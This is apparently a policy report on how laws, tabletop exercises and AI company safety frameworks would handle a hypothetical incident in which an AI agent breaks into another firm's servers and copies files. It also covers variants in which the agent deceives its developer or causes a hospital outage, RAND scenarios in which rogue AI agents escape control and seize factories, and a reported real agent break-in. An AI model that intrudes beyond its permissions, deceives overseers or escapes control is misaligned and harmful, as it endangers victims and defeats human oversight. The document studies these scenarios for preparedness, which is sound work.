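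Suppose that a researcher sends the standard case and its variants to a lawyer in each of five jurisdictions, and that the company's model is large enough to fall under all the laws on frontier AI. In early December 2026 the lawyers would start from these rules:

| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
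| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Attorney General and the state emergency agency | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code | In force |
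| China, measures on cybersecurity incidents | Operator of the affected network | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the body that supervises it and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force |

When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three American laws cut the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The laws differ in when the 24 hours start. In California they start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the act in the legal database Counsel Stack. In New York a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the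 same test in the Illinois bill.

The standard case meets none of California's four triggers, so California requires no report. The answer should be the same in New York and Illinois, because the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The states' different deadlines therefore don't affect this case, although New York and Illinois allow only a fifth as much time to report as California does.

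The answer doesn't depend on whether the test was internal. New York's reporting form must record whether an incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the law plainly covers some events inside companies. Members of the public, including the victim, can also use the form, but in the standard case the victim doesn't know anything has happened.

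In the hospital variant, the 24-hour duty to warn of imminent danger would begin only after a patient had been harmed, unless the agent had deceived its developer. An outage at a hospital can endanger patients within minutes, but the duty applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Without deception, a loss of control counts as one only when it kills or injures somebody.

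The American answers are the same for the open-weights variant. Publishing the weights makes one of California's four triggers, theft of the weights, almost impossible to meet. If a stranger's copy had carried out the intrusion, the company might never discover it, in which case the 15 days would never start.

European answers would differ from the American ones and from each other. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies that signed the voluntary code accept fixed deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights.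 A lawyer who reads only the code would give the company in the standard case five days. A lawyer who starts from the Act's narrower definition of a serious incident might give it fifteen days if the files held personal data, or might find no duty to report at all. In the hospital variant, the deadline falls to two days if the outage counts as irreversible. The same rules apply if the company publishes the weights, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

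The closest Chinese rules cover cybersecurity in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in September 2025, and they took effect that November. Network operators must report incidents ranked "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. The deadlines are the shortest of the five, but the duty to report falls mainly on whoever runs the damaged network. If the agent had broken into a Chinese firm, that firm would have to report the break-in within four hours, even though it did not know about it. In the hospital variant, the rules could work as intended because a hospital would notice its own outage.

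| | Standard case | Open-weights variant | Hospital variant, no injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| EU, company that signed the code | Probably 5 days, but open to dispute | The same | 2 days if the outage is irreversible; otherwise open to dispute |
| China | Victim's duty, if the leak is large enough | The same | Hospital's duty, within hours, if the outage is serious enough |

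European law also places duties on victims. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the firm whose files the agent copied would have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. Answers to the Trento questionnaire would include this duty, which a table limited to AI laws would omit, because reporters must mention rules from outside the field.

The three levels also explain the Californian answer. At the first level, the statute imposes no duty, and courts have had little time to interpret it since it took effect in January 2026. At the second, legislators narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The gap is therefore deliberate, and a judge is unlikely to close it by interpreting the statute broadly. The third level would include the fact that only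 the company has logs of what its agent did.

### Testing the triggers on real incidents

A questionnaire shows what a rule requires in one case, but not whether the rule catches the incidents that legislators had in mind. Gomez and colleagues examined that question for the law as it stood in April 2026. Their criteria for international escalation, drawn from the AI Act, SB 53 and older reporting systems in health, finance and other fields, could treat the standard case as either "escalate" or "alert". They applied the criteria to ten incidents and asked whether each would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time.

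The criteria have eight steps. The assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the event and whether the law excludes the field, as it often does for military uses. The assessor then immediately escalates any incident involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control. For other incidents, the assessor groups the incident with earlier ones that share its cause, then rates the harm on a five-level scale. The last steps cover spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

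Of the ten incidents, five were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". State-backed hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code against targets in several countries was escalated at once. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had left a database exposed with 1.5 million access tokens in it, but this led only to an alert because the known damage was small. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting was also discarded, because the AI system was a possible means of detection rather than a cause.

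Gomez and colleagues then varied details such as the number of countries affected and whether the developer's data were available. They name the details that they varied but do not list which changes altered which results, so the study gives no equivalent of the sensitivities that a factorial survey measures. Its main findings concern four weaknesses in how legislators design triggers:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
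- Legislators assess incidents one at a time. Users of xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, and each image on its own might rate as minor. EU rules for financial firms require them to combine related incidents that share a cause.
- Some thresholds are hard to apply. "Infringement of fundamental rights" is too vague for a developer to test against its logs. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars are precise, but they miss a breach that affects 10,000 people.
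- The laws assume events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people. Gomez and colleagues propose to treat such harm as banks treat fraud losses, and to report it when the rate rises above an agreed tolerance.

The first weakness applies to the standard case, which three American laws would not require anyone to report. The fourth weakness also limits fixed scenarios, because a case with a clear beginning can't represent a harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations.

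The ten classifications are less firm than the four weaknesses, because the researchers applied their own criteria and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The paper reports that the chatbot harms and the Grok images escalated at the severity step, which requires a rating of 4 or 5, even though neither reached level 4 in any single category on the scale's own definitions. The escalation must then have depended on a judgement about the combined harm, for which the scale has no rule.

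Their reading of SB 53 illustrates Whitford's worry about relying on one reporter. Citing section 1107, they state that theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage. The definition that governs reports to the Office of Emergency Services includes only death and bodily injury. A researcher who relied on one expert for California could get either definition.

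### Law as written and law as applied

All these answers describe what should happen if everyone follows the rules. The best test of how well such answers describe practice comes from business regulation, where the World Bank also runs *Enterprise Surveys*, in which managers report what happened to their own firms. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compares the experts' answers with the managers' reports in over 100 countries, using three procedures that both sources cover: getting an operating permit, getting a construction permit and importing goods.

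The official times in *Doing Business* had little in common with the times firms reported. The median official time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms that had obtained one reported 59 days on average. The official time ranged from 77 days in the country with the quickest legal procedures to 601 in the slowest. Over that range, the predicted time for a favoured firm, quicker than three-quarters of its competitors, rose by 2.7 days. For a firm among the slowest tenth, it rose by 130 days, and all of that increase came at the lower end of the official range. When reforms cut a country's official time, the times its firms reported were as likely to rise as to fall.

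Firms in the same country reported very different times for the same procedure. According to *Doing Business*, starting a business in Ecuador took 65 days, but among 265 Ecuadorian firms with an operating licence, the fastest tenth got it within a day and 90% got it within 60 days. In India in 2014, the official time for a construction permit was about 180 days, while firms reported anywhere from one to 365 days, with an average of 33 (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019, *Doing business in a deals world*). *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that in Africa, firms within a country differed more than country averages did. It argues that many firms face "deals" instead of rules, and that the result depends on connections, bribes or a fixer.

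If AI regulation worked this way, a table with one deadline per country would leave out most of the variation, because two companies with the same incident in the same state could get quite different treatment.

Some of the gap arises because the questions differed. The Bank's experts estimated how long a firm would need if it completed every legal step, while the surveys recorded how long real firms took, including those that skipped steps. The reported times exclude firms that gave up on a permit. So the comparison doesn't show that the lawyers misread their own law. As Alfaro and colleagues note, a measure of the rules and a measure of practice can both be accurate and still differ.

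The World Bank abandoned its Doing Business index in September 2021, after reviews had found irregularities in the scores of China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Governments followed their rankings closely, and some pressed the Bank's staff or the local experts to change the scores. In 2020 a whistleblower reported that staff had altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the Bank suspended publication that August. Rankings could also mislead without any manipulation, because the method changed between editions. India rose from 130th to 100th in 2017, but the improvement was much smaller when other researchers applied one method to both years.

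The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It combines experts' accounts of the rules with surveys of firms and has no overall ranking. Alfaro and colleagues had recommended something similar. They also wanted the Bank to keep respondents anonymous and to publish each person's answers. Both ideas would suit a comparison of AI regulators, whose staff may hesitate to describe a gap in their own law if they are named.

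Legal cases are still useful despite the results on permits. A company deciding whether to report has to start from the statute, and an expert with a well-specified case is a good guide to what the statute requires. Kar and colleagues found that rules had some effect on what firms experienced. The link was weak, but it was stronger in countries that could enforce their rules. Where enforcement capacity was very low and the rules were strict, stricter rules went with less compliance.

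Most of this evidence concerns permits in developing countries, and the jurisdictions in the table above have stronger administrations than most of those countries. For AI incidents, however, enforcement depends on whether the authority can find out that something happened. An inspector can see a building put up without a permit, but in the standard case only the company's employees can see the breach. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry* and note that developers, who see almost all the early signs, have the least reason to report them. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and an auditor might find a breach that a company had not disclosed.

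California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which will provide some evidence on practice. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report. If the company in the standard case followed the statute exactly, its breach would not appear in these reports.

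## Tabletop exercises with government officials

Even where no law requires anyone to report the standard case, an official who heard of it would have to decide whether to warn the victim, call the other country's government or press the company to switch the agent off. In a tabletop exercise, officials play roles and make such choices together under time pressure. Much of the published work on AI crises comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation.

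### The "Day After" format

RAND's AI exercises adapt the "Day After" method, which its researchers developed earlier for defence planning. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) apply it to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. They expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in reaction to particular crises, so they want to learn beforehand which information, tools and plans officials would try to use.

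A session lasts two hours, and the ten to sixteen players don't need to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned post, but they need not imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

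The first turn opens with intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the players' objectives, the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences of each. The players recommend one of these options, which RAND calls courses of action, to the president. In the second turn, the expert describes a new development, usually for the worse, and the group repeats the discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks how the first decisions look in hindsight. Some groups also *backcast*, working back from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

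RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that handles the first turn well gets the same second turn as one that does nothing. Players may find this unfair, but every group has to answer the same questions for their responses to be comparable.

A notetaker records the discussion and listens for *key issues* (judgements on which the group's recommendations depend), *capabilities* the players wish they had, and *playbooks* (plans they wish somebody had written). The notetaker also records needs that the players only imply. Afterwards, analysts who watched the session pick out the most important issues from the notes. After running a scenario several times, they compare the notes and publish a joint list.

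In the Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, every group doubted that the government could switch off robots, vehicles and control systems nationwide. The analysts turned this doubt into a key issue, namely which systems the government could shut down separately. They used this issue to define a capability, a targeted shutdown carried out with the manufacturers, and then derived a playbook for using that capability without catastrophic effects on the public.

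The method works well for finding gaps in a government's preparations but less well for comparing governments, because the analysts collect concerns and do not tally decisions. They also have to judge which remarks mattered, and Smith and colleagues don't report how often two analysts would identify the same issues from the same notes. Two hours of conversation are probably harder to classify than the written university policies that coders disagreed about.

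The light role-play also affects how to interpret the answers. A player who does not have to imitate the current Secretary of State mostly says what a sensible Secretary of State should do. Even if the player once held the job, that is closer to an opinion about what is right than to a forecast.

### Four runs of the Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies in the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that the attackers were autonomous AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and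 begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown.

The four groups were quite different. "Principals" in this table are people who hold or have held senior decision-making posts.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
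| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth group. The third group was mostly junior analysts. RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from other agencies with national security duties, then people whom earlier invitees or RAND's experts recommended, and officials who had shown an interest in AI. These players probably knew and cared more about AI than the people who would have the same roles in a real crisis.

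In the first turn, players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further. Players saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

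They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in every group wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

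In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also thought international cooperation, including with China, would be essential, and wanted officials to set up and use a channel to Beijing before any crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

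Responses in the first turn depend heavily on who participants think was responsible, which RAND deliberately left out. If one country's group recommends military deterrence and another's recommends calling Beijing, the two governments might have different policies, or they might have the same policy and suspect different culprits. To tell which, the organiser would have to ask each group who it thought was responsible, and how sure it was, before asking what it would do. The standard case avoids this problem by naming the culprit.

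Smith and colleagues don't say whom each group blamed or what it finally recommended, so readers can't check whether the fourth group, made up entirely of people with government experience, chose differently from the third. The results they do report suggest that the groups varied. The public's reaction came up in two of the four runs, and only one group pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. Worries about security and civil rights came up in two runs that included backcasting, a step that RAND uses only with some groups. A researcher who had held only one session would have missed some of these points without knowing it.

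RAND also made small changes to the scenario text and the prepared options after earlier runs, to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible when the aim is to find gaps, but it means that the four groups did not answer exactly the same case. RAND's plans for later runs include letting players identify the attacker quickly, or giving them better-protected infrastructure. If RAND changed one such detail at a time and assigned the versions at random, the exercise would resemble a factorial survey with groups in place of individuals. If only later groups get the new version, its effect will be mixed up with differences in the players and the date.

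### What players already believe

Other RAND exercises suggest that players' recommendations depend heavily on beliefs they already held. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about competition with China. In the first turn, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

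Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI as a threat to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

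The largest of these series concerned biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 players. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely amplifies biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

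Including the Robot Insurgency, there have been twenty runs of three scenarios, all about what the United States should do. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, has described plans to report on other scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and eventually to synthesize them all.

These results mean that a comparison between countries can depend on who is invited. If an organiser invited mostly AI safety researchers in one capital and mostly defence officials in another, the two groups might disagree about China even if their governments did not.

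### FlowGPT in three European countries

RAND has also used the format in Europe, playing one scenario with officials of three governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet.

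In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so restricting the model would mean admitting a failure and damaging a company the state regards as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same capabilities, few safeguards and published weights, so the government loses the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

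Shamir and colleagues count six issues that dominated the discussions, although their list has seven entries. They also give six priorities for preparation, most of which correspond to one of the issues:

| Issue in the discussions | Related priority |
|---|---|
| When do AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis? | Agree thresholds in advance |
| How should the government treat a company it has backed? | Require developers to share information, using public funding and procurement as leverage |
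| How can it manage risks that it can't measure? | Build independent capacity to evaluate AI |
| How can it protect critical infrastructure? | Review cyberdefences before a crisis |
| Which allies, and perhaps adversaries, should it inform? | Prepare international arrangements that can start quickly |

The two remaining issues were misuse of open-weight models and how to use the crisis to build lasting institutions. The remaining priority was communication. Players found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

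The European priorities overlap with the American ones. In the Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and FlowGPT exercises, players concluded that the government needed its own means of judging what an AI model can do. The scenarios, players and countries all differed, so this agreement is decent evidence that the worry is widespread among the kind of people who attend such exercises, but it doesn't show whether Germans and Americans are equally worried.

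The published results also do not allow a comparison among the three European countries, because Shamir and colleagues' summary pools the findings "across all three sessions" and attributes no answer to a particular country. If the German group had wanted to suspend FlowGPT at once and the French group had defended its developer, the summary would still have listed "engaging a national AI champion" without showing the disagreement. An issue that mattered a great deal in only one country might have been left out. The exercise comes closer than any other published one to the design a comparison needs, because it used one script with three sets of real officials, but the summary does not report whether or how the countries' answers differed.

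Separate results would also need careful reading, because the scenario was not fully uniform across groups. Each group presumably imagined its own state as FlowGPT's sponsor, and officials from a country that already had a state-backed AI company may have had that company in mind. The French and German cabinets also have different powers, so the same role gave players different means of acting.

### Differences between countries and differences between groups

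Even with separate results, three sessions in three countries would reveal little. Suppose that an organiser puts the standard case to one group in each country and asks whether it would order the company to suspend the agent. Suppose also that the countries don't differ at all, and that in each of them half of all possible groups would order the suspension. The chance that all three groups say yes is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the chance that all three say no is the same. The chance of a split result is therefore

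> 1 − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.75

In three out of four studies, the countries would appear to disagree, and the organiser might write a paper explaining why. The explanation would be wrong, because the apparent disagreement would come only from which group happened to take part in each country.

A split becomes unlikely only when nearly all groups would make the same decision. If a share *p* of groups in every country would order the suspension, the chance of a split is 3 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That chance is 48% when *p* is 80%, and about 14% when *p* is 95%.

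Even a large difference between countries would be hard to recognise from one session in each. If 90% of German groups, 50% of Dutch groups and 10% of French groups would order the suspension, the three sessions would give a split result 91% of the time. If the rate were 50% in all three countries, the result would still be split 75% of the time, so an organiser could learn very little from a split. A prediction made in advance would help. A forecast that Germany would suspend the agent and France would not would be correct 81% of the time if the large difference were real, and 25% of the time if there were no difference.

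To separate the two kinds of variation, the organiser has to hold several sessions in each country. Each group's answer can be thought of as

> group's answer = country's average + that group's deviation from it

With one session per country, the organiser sees only the combined effect of differences between countries and differences between groups. With several, the organiser can measure how much groups from the same country vary and subtract that from the variation among countries. In this invented example, four groups in each of three countries each agree on a rating from 1 to 5 for how urgently their government should act.

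| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Country Y | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Country Z | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

In the first sessions alone, X is two points above Y, but after four sessions the gap is one point. The *variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean (with a small correction for sample size). The variance among groups within a country averages 0.56 here, so even if the countries were identical, the averages of four groups would have a variance of about 0.56 ÷ 4 = 0.14. The three averages in the table have a variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.25 − 0.14 = 0.11 for true differences between countries. On this estimate, the variance among groups within a country is about five times the variance among countries. If the countries were identical, the averages would still be spread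 this widely by chance in roughly one study out of five.

Repeating an exercise often enough to compare countries would take many officials. Suppose that 70% of groups in one country would order a suspension, compared with 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organiser would need more than 20 sessions in each country. With at least fifteen officials per session, as in the European exercises, that means more than 300 senior officials per country. RAND's most repeated scenario, Viral Uplift, had ten sessions in all.

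Counting players instead of groups doesn't add independent observations, because players in a group hear one another. The Robot Insurgency's 50 players formed four groups, so the exercise produced four independent group decisions. If a former deputy secretary spoke first and persuaded the rest of the group, their dozen matching opinions would count as only one independent opinion.

A cheaper remedy is to have every player write down a private answer before the discussion starts. Those answers are independent, so seventeen officials per country would give seventeen observations. Percentages based on them would still have a margin of error of about 24 points either way, but they would be much more informative than a single yes or no per country. Asking again after the discussion would show how much it had changed the players' answers.

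Organisers can reduce some of the variation between groups by using the same facilitators in every country, or at least rotating them. They could also give each group the same mix of ministries and seniority, which the four Robot Insurgency groups did not have. They cannot plan other sources of variation, such as who speaks first.

### The standard case as an exercise

A government has nothing to decide until it learns of the break-in, so the standard case needs one added sentence before officials can play it. That sentence, identical in every country, could say that the company has told the government in confidence. The prepared options could be to ask the company to suspend the agent, to inform the victim's government, or to wait for the company's own investigation. At the end of the first turn, each group would record on a form which of the six responses, from reporting to cooperation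 abroad, it would choose and how many members disagreed.

The second turn could introduce the hospital variant. To measure the outage's effect, though, the organiser would have to give half the groups in each country, chosen at random, the hospital variant from the start. Comparing each group's first answer with its second would not isolate that effect, because by the second turn the players have been talking for an hour, and anyone who has attended an exercise before expects things to get worse. Running both versions doubles the number of sessions, or halves the number available for comparing countries on the standard case.

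### A game without a script

Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, takes the opposite approach to RAND's. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three of its co-authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players, in teams representing two states and two technology companies.

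Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among lines of AI development, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. The facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and sometimes a die roll. One team's theft of another's technology can change the rest of the game, so after the first turn, teams in different games face different situations.

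Letting players choose their own moves produces moves that a list of prepared options might exclude. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games, and it often surprised the victims late in the game. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened because governments imposed it on companies. Government policy was usually slow and reactive. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this may reflect the players' personal views. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI risk.

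These results can't be used to compare governments, because a British student playing China shows only how that student thinks China would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and that confidence did not necessarily mean accuracy. Even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

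The facilitators also introduce variation, which RAND's fixed second turn avoids. For example, they differed in how they handled an attempt to nationalise a company, and one such decision can determine the outcome of a game. The three facilitators also designed the game and helped write the study, and they had filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The study's conclusions are therefore based on experienced people's recollections of a long series of games, and they can suggest what to put into a fixed scenario.

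Organisers who work with governments also vary the format. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes one in which members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US government against an AI agent that played the Chinese government. If the Canadian officials and the members of Congress reached different conclusions, the difference could be due to the scenario, the format or the opponent as easily as to the country.

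### The G7's planned exercises

The finance ministries and central banks of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, may be the first to hold regular joint exercises on AI risks. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, citing Reuters, reported that they had decided at a meeting in Bangkok to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October 2026. Officials had given no date as of the next day, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The French G7 presidency's communiqué was vaguer. As quoted in *G7*, a dispatch from the Italian news agency Radiocor, it said that ministers had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness.

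In a G7 exercise on 18 May 2026, finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities played through a cyberattack that hit all seven countries at once, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026). Because the aim was a unified response, the result, like that of CISA's 2024 exercise, would not show any disagreements that participants resolved during the exercise.

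The planned exercises could serve both purposes with little extra work. Before the joint session begins, each country's authorities could separately write down what they would do in the first hours and whom they would call. One round of these notes would prove little, because if seven countries answered a question that divides opinion evenly, at least one would differ from the others 98% of the time by chance. But the Cyber Expert Group has adopted a long-term strategy of holding its simulations more often. If the same authorities wrote notes each time, a country that kept giving the same unusual answer would begin to stand out from the chance variation. The organisers would need new scenarios of similar difficulty, because officials who had played one before would know what was coming.

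## What AI companies say they would do

In the standard case, only the AI company's staff know what happened, so the company is the first to decide whether to switch the agent off, call the victim or contact an authority. Nobody appears to have asked several AI companies how they would handle the same hypothetical incident and published the answers. The nearest substitutes are the companies' published safety policies, their replies to questionnaires, and the exercises they take part in.

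### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company promises to take certain steps as its models become more dangerous. Many of the promises have the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y", so each one states how the company would respond to a hypothetical case it chose itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "critical" level in any of them, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

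These promises depend on what a model can do in tests, whereas the standard case describes something a model did. The agent may have entered the other firm's servers with a sophisticated new attack or with a password left in a file. Using the password would show little about the model's skill, so the company could honestly conclude that the model had crossed no threshold and that its if-then promises required nothing. OpenAI has also distinguished incidents from capabilities in its own statements. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed the Hugging Face break-in and, "separately", early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity.

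The frameworks partly answer two of the questions that the standard case raises: who decides and who is told. Much of the comparison below comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. The comparison also draws on Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

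| Company | Who decides | Whom the company tells |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company, though a trust that helps to choose its board can request outside review of its risk reports | The public, through those reports |
| OpenAI | Its leaders, who can override an internal Safety Advisory Group | No written duty to tell any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear whether anyone except senior executives can halt a release | Governments, if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety; the company only "aims" to do this |
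| Meta | Unclear; it is developing a procedure for taking staff reports of violations to its Chief AI Officer | No commitment found in 2025 |

All of these arrangements concern dangerous models in general, and none would oblige a company to call the firm whose files its agent had copied. Anthropic once had a firmer rule about notifying governments. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 edition quotes its promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed a safety level above the company's second. That rule also depended on the model's capability, so a break-in by a weaker model would not have triggered it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

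The companies' frameworks have become looser about stopping a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. Any company can do that without a policy, so the statement doesn't help predict whether Anthropic would pause.

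Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Companies might set a similar condition for sharing information with competitors. But the standard case would require much less than a pause in development. A company could suspend one agent for a week without waiting for its rivals, and the pledges about red lines don't indicate whether it would.

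OpenAI has written more about incidents since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, includes early guidelines on investigating incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. Researchers can compare these documents with how OpenAI handles its next incident, but can't use them to test whether it kept its word in July, because it hadn't yet written them.

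### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, press reports and the companies' survey replies. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades predate the break-ins that companies disclosed that summer.

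The survey has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing, 3 on the internal use of models, and 9 on safety practices. Two are relevant to incidents, but none describes a specific case.

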